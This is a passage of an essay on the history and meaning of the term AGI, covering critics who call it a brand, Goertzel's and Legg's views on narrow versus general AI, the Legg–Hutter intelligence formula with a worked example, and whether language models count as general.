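As companies took up the term, critics began to argue that it was a brand and not a scientific concept. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make this case in *The Myth of AGI* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), arguing that definitions vary to suit the finances of whoever offers them, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a threshold of $100 billion in profit.

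Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, and calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". *Intelligence artificielle générale* (Guillaud, 2025) summarises the features Heaven thinks belief in AGI shares with conspiracy theories: a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, the promise of a better future for believers who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of rescue from the horrors of this world.

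Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of futurist movements, among them transhumanism, which seeks to overcome human limits through technology. Goertzel is one example. In 2010 he predicted "spacetime engineering" and scientific "future magic", in a line that Gebru and Torres quote and Globaia reproduces.

Goertzel's account supports much of this. He told Muehlhauser that a main goal of his early efforts was to make it easier to attract "a lot of money or volunteer research collaborators" for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's projects. He knew Voss and some of the others he approached for the book from transhumanist circles. Klein came to AGI through his interest in living forever, and turned to conferences after failing to find investors.

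The charge that AGI is only a dream is weaker when applied to the 2000s. Heaven attacks the idea of a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything, but Goertzel had conceded that no real system would be totally general, and the name he chose didn't require a machine to outperform anyone. The term's flexibility, which Heaven complains of, is a real problem, as the announcements of September 2026 showed, but it arose partly because Legg didn't define the term and partly because companies later redefined it.

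Wang replies to such criticism that AGI is the original aim of AI under a new name, which researchers needed because "AI" had come to mean specialised work. Voss and Jovanović say the same, and Legg calls AGI "the old dream of AI". The broad aims of the Dartmouth proposal support this view, so Wang is right that the goal did not begin with futurists in the 2000s. He does not answer the complaint about money, but McCarthy and his colleagues had also used a new name to raise money when they introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding application to the Rockefeller Foundation.

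## What made a program narrow, and whether narrow research would lead to AGI

Goertzel usually called a program narrow if it couldn't use what it had learned on one task to do better on another, an ability known as transfer. He gave two examples in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), his reply to McDermott. A chess program's skill doesn't help it play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and a program that diagnoses kidney cancer is useless for diagnosing gall bladder cancer. A human chess master or cancer doctor would start the second task well ahead of a beginner.

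Programmers can adapt a chess program to shogi by keeping the search procedure, putting in the new rules and writing a new formula for scoring positions. Goertzel credited the general intelligence to the programmers and not to the program, because they had noticed what the two games have in common. Legg and Hutter made the same point in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) about Deep Blue, which people would have had to rework if the rules of chess changed.

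In a talk published the same year, Goertzel (2007) said that to pass the test, an AGI should be able to learn a game from examples and work out the rules on its own, much as a person who moves to a new country picks up the language and customs. He admitted that the definition was fuzzy. It put AGI somewhere between narrow AI and a totally general intelligence like Hutter's AIXI.

The result of the test also depends on whether it is applied to the learning method or to the trained program. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It used the same learning procedure for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the chess network was no help at shogi. The method was fairly general, but each trained network was as narrow as Goertzel's example.

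### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition precise enough to compare any two machines. From the definitions that psychologists had offered, they distilled a single sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent, which can be any program, animal or person that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment, μ (mu), produces the observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum, Σ, covers every such environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

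K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it, and simple environments count for much more than complex ones. Because there are infinitely many environments, they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter based their weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula fits all four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter thought agents that prefer the simpler answer should, on average, score higher on a measure of intelligence.

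For example, in a toy case with three environments, the specialist is perfect in the most complex one and useless in the other two, while the generalist is mediocre in all three.

| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | about 0.001 | about 0.188 |

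The generalist's total is nearly 200 times the specialist's. Legg and Hutter came to the same conclusion about Deep Blue. It plays chess extremely well, but its universal intelligence is "very low" because chess is complex enough that it gets little weight in the measure, and Deep Blue scores little on anything else. They ranked it below a very simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations and picks the best one nine times out of ten.

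Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and suggested estimating an agent's score from a large sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and conceded that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

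A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, which Legg and Hutter called the reference machine. Suppose a different reference machine had the third toy environment almost built in, so that it needed 2 bits to describe the third and 10 to describe the first. The two weights would swap, and the specialist would win by 0.25 to 0.188. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. But Leike and Hutter later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that the measure is "entirely subjective", because the theory doesn't settle which reference machine to use.

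The preference for simple environments is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in them hardly affects its score. In the toy case, an agent that was perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the other two would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. So the formula doesn't strictly measure breadth, because a specialist can outscore a generalist if its speciality is simple enough.

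### Measuring breadth separately

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) tried to fix this with a separate measure of generality, intended to distinguish general from narrow AI rigorously. He also replaced Legg and Hutter's fixed weights with weights the user chooses for different goals and environments, because real intelligences are partly adapted to particular surroundings.

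Another version of Goertzel's measure divides an agent's success by the computing resources it uses. Legg and Hutter had rejected this idea, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Goertzel had more reason to count resources because he thought limited resources were the whole difficulty of AI.

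In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) restates the measure of breadth and calls it "largely orthogonal" to how capable an agent is. The calculation multiplies the agent's success in each context by that context's weight, then divides each product by the sum of these products to give each context's share of the agent's competence. Breadth is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread.

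If all the agents in the toy case use the same resources, a specialist in any one environment has a breadth of zero, and the generalist has a breadth of about 0.94 bits. An agent that scored only 0.05 in each environment would have the same breadth as the generalist, so breadth is informative only alongside a measure of ability.

This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "narrow" than the Legg–Hutter score, because it allows a program to be both narrow and excellent. But somebody still has to list the contexts and weight them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any way of doing this is arbitrary, because there are so many possible goals and environments. They accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, but deny that a single scale can capture them.

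### Whether narrow results would add up

Kurzweil and Goertzel agreed on which programs were narrow but disagreed about where narrow research would lead, and their shared term made the disagreement easy to miss. Kurzweil treated narrowness as something engineers could gradually reduce. In the opening chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel allowed that solving narrow problems helped "to a certain extent", but thought it helped much less than most researchers believed. They reasoned that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole mind.

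A designer who cares only about winning at chess will build something like Deep Blue. A system that also has to explain its moves, learn other games and apply what it learns to other problems needs to represent chess in a form its other abilities can use, and making the search faster doesn't help with that.

If Pennachin and Goertzel were right, engineers couldn't expect to get a general system by connecting narrow ones. The two said that combining modules from different schools of AI was unworkable because the approaches differed in too many ways. In Novamente, they had tried to give several methods a common way of representing knowledge, and found that most of the ideas had to be "reinvented".

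The chapter's historical evidence is less convincing. The General Problem Solver, an early program that broke goals into subgoals, could solve simple puzzles but did no learning. Cyc, begun in the 1980s to encode common sense in logic, produced a useful database but drifted away from general intelligence. Both began with general ambitions, so they show that the goal was hard, but they don't show that progress on narrow tasks was no help in reaching it. Goertzel's 2007 talk has better examples. He thought researchers in the 1960s would have expected programs like Deep Blue, the mathematics software Mathematica and Google to be big steps towards machines that think. In his view, such programs supplied "useful tools and insights" but had not brought such machines closer.

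*Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* reports the view that specialisation made AI more rigorous, because researchers began to build on existing theories and to support their claims with theorems or experiments. The AGI researchers had few theorems or experiments to support their own designs.

Goertzel later called his side of the argument the "core AGI hypothesis". It holds that creating systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "qualitatively different" from creating narrower ones (Goertzel 2023, *Generative AI vs. AGI*). Most researchers around the AGI conferences accepted some version of it. Many people who took up AGI after the success of deep learning instead expected existing systems to reach AGI through incremental improvement, a view much closer to Kurzweil's.

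### How language models became general

General-purpose language models are the best test of this dispute so far. They grew out of work on specific language tasks, and the first transformer, in 2017, was a translation system. OpenAI then used the design for models trained to predict the next word in a large and varied collection of text. GPT-2, in 2019, could summarise passages and answer questions about them without separate training for either task. GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, could often perform a task after being given a few examples in its prompt. Developers later added training on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers.

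The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, observes that landmark systems from the Perceptron to AlphaFold were each trained for a particular purpose. Language models were too, but their training unexpectedly produced something general. Sloan concludes that AGI has arrived.

Kurzweil was right that work on narrow tasks could lead to broader systems, and that more computing power would help. Engineers built those systems by training one model on broad data, and it learned many tasks. Kurzweil had described a different route, in which they would combine specialised methods with principles taken from brain scans.

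Pennachin and Goertzel were right that combining narrow programs would not produce general intelligence. Nobody made a chatbot by joining a chess program to a translator and a medical expert system. Their argument about isolated abilities also holds up well for translation, where models trained on all kinds of text now do what Och's generation built dedicated systems to do. But Goertzel was too dismissive of narrow research. The transformer came from a project on one task and became the basis of systems that do thousands, which makes it a stepping stone from narrow research to more general systems.

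Pennachin and Goertzel had written that AGI might come from methods "totally unrelated" to the ones in their book. By 2024 Goertzel was citing the rapid growth of narrow AI as a reason to expect AGI within three to eight years.

### Whether language models are still narrow

A language model can discuss both subjects in each of Goertzel's two examples, chess and shogi in one and kidney cancer and gall bladder cancer in the other, without any reprogramming. But its training data covers all four, so it may not be transferring knowledge from one subject to another.

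Goertzel made much the same objection in 2023. He classified the models of the time as narrow AI, though their scope was broad compared with any individual human mind, and proposed "closed-scope" as a clearer term. He thought their scope was some subset of the tasks that people had already demonstrated on the Internet. Humans could go beyond such a scope, he argued, since a hundred years earlier nobody knew how to do many of the things now found online. He concluded that improving language models step by step would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though they might form a significant part of a system that did.

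He conceded that the verdict depends on the test. He thought a language model with a somewhat better grasp of reality and the right connections to the outside world might come quite close to matching people by Nilsson's practical standard, which is whether a machine can do most paid work.

Newer models are still uneven. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, quoted in R&D World, calls them "very jagged" but superhuman at many tasks. Jaggedness is different from narrowness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI is likely to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability in some areas and errors that few people would make in others. On their view, neither failing an easy question nor scoring high on an IQ test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

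Pennachin and Goertzel conceded in 2006 that human intelligence is also "not all that general". Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract, for example, but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation. Pennachin and Goertzel attributed this to specialised brain circuits for things our ancestors needed, such as vision and social life. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe extend this point to any intelligence with limited resources, which they expect to combine general principles with structures suited to its surroundings. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score much higher on their measure of intelligence than some existing learning algorithms.

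Legg, unlike Goertzel, classed the models of 2023 as general. *Levels of AGI*, which he wrote that year with Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues, sorts systems by their level of performance and by whether they are narrow or general. It lists Deep Blue as a narrow system at the "virtuoso" level, which means better than at least 99% of skilled adults. It lists ChatGPT as general but only at the "emerging" level, roughly that of an unskilled person. Goertzel and Legg disagreed less about what the models could do than about whether covering so many tasks was enough to make them general, or whether they also had to go well beyond what they had been trained on.

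In his 2025 interview with Google DeepMind, Legg described the models as uneven. They could use more languages and recall more facts than any person, but were weaker at visual reasoning and at learning new skills over a long period. He did not think they met his definition of AGI yet. Learning on the job is close to what Goertzel had asked for in 2007, and a model that can't do it well has a real limitation even if it can already do most tasks.

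Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that people who say AGI is here have redefined the term. He says it originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including the ability to transfer learning to new situations, rather than success on a fixed set of tests. He is right that transfer was part of the contrast with narrow AI from the beginning. But Goertzel and Legg's term didn't originally require a system to match people at everything or be reliable at every easy task. By the original standard, a model that can converse, translate and write software is no longer narrow, though how well it handles problems unlike those in its training is still a fair question.
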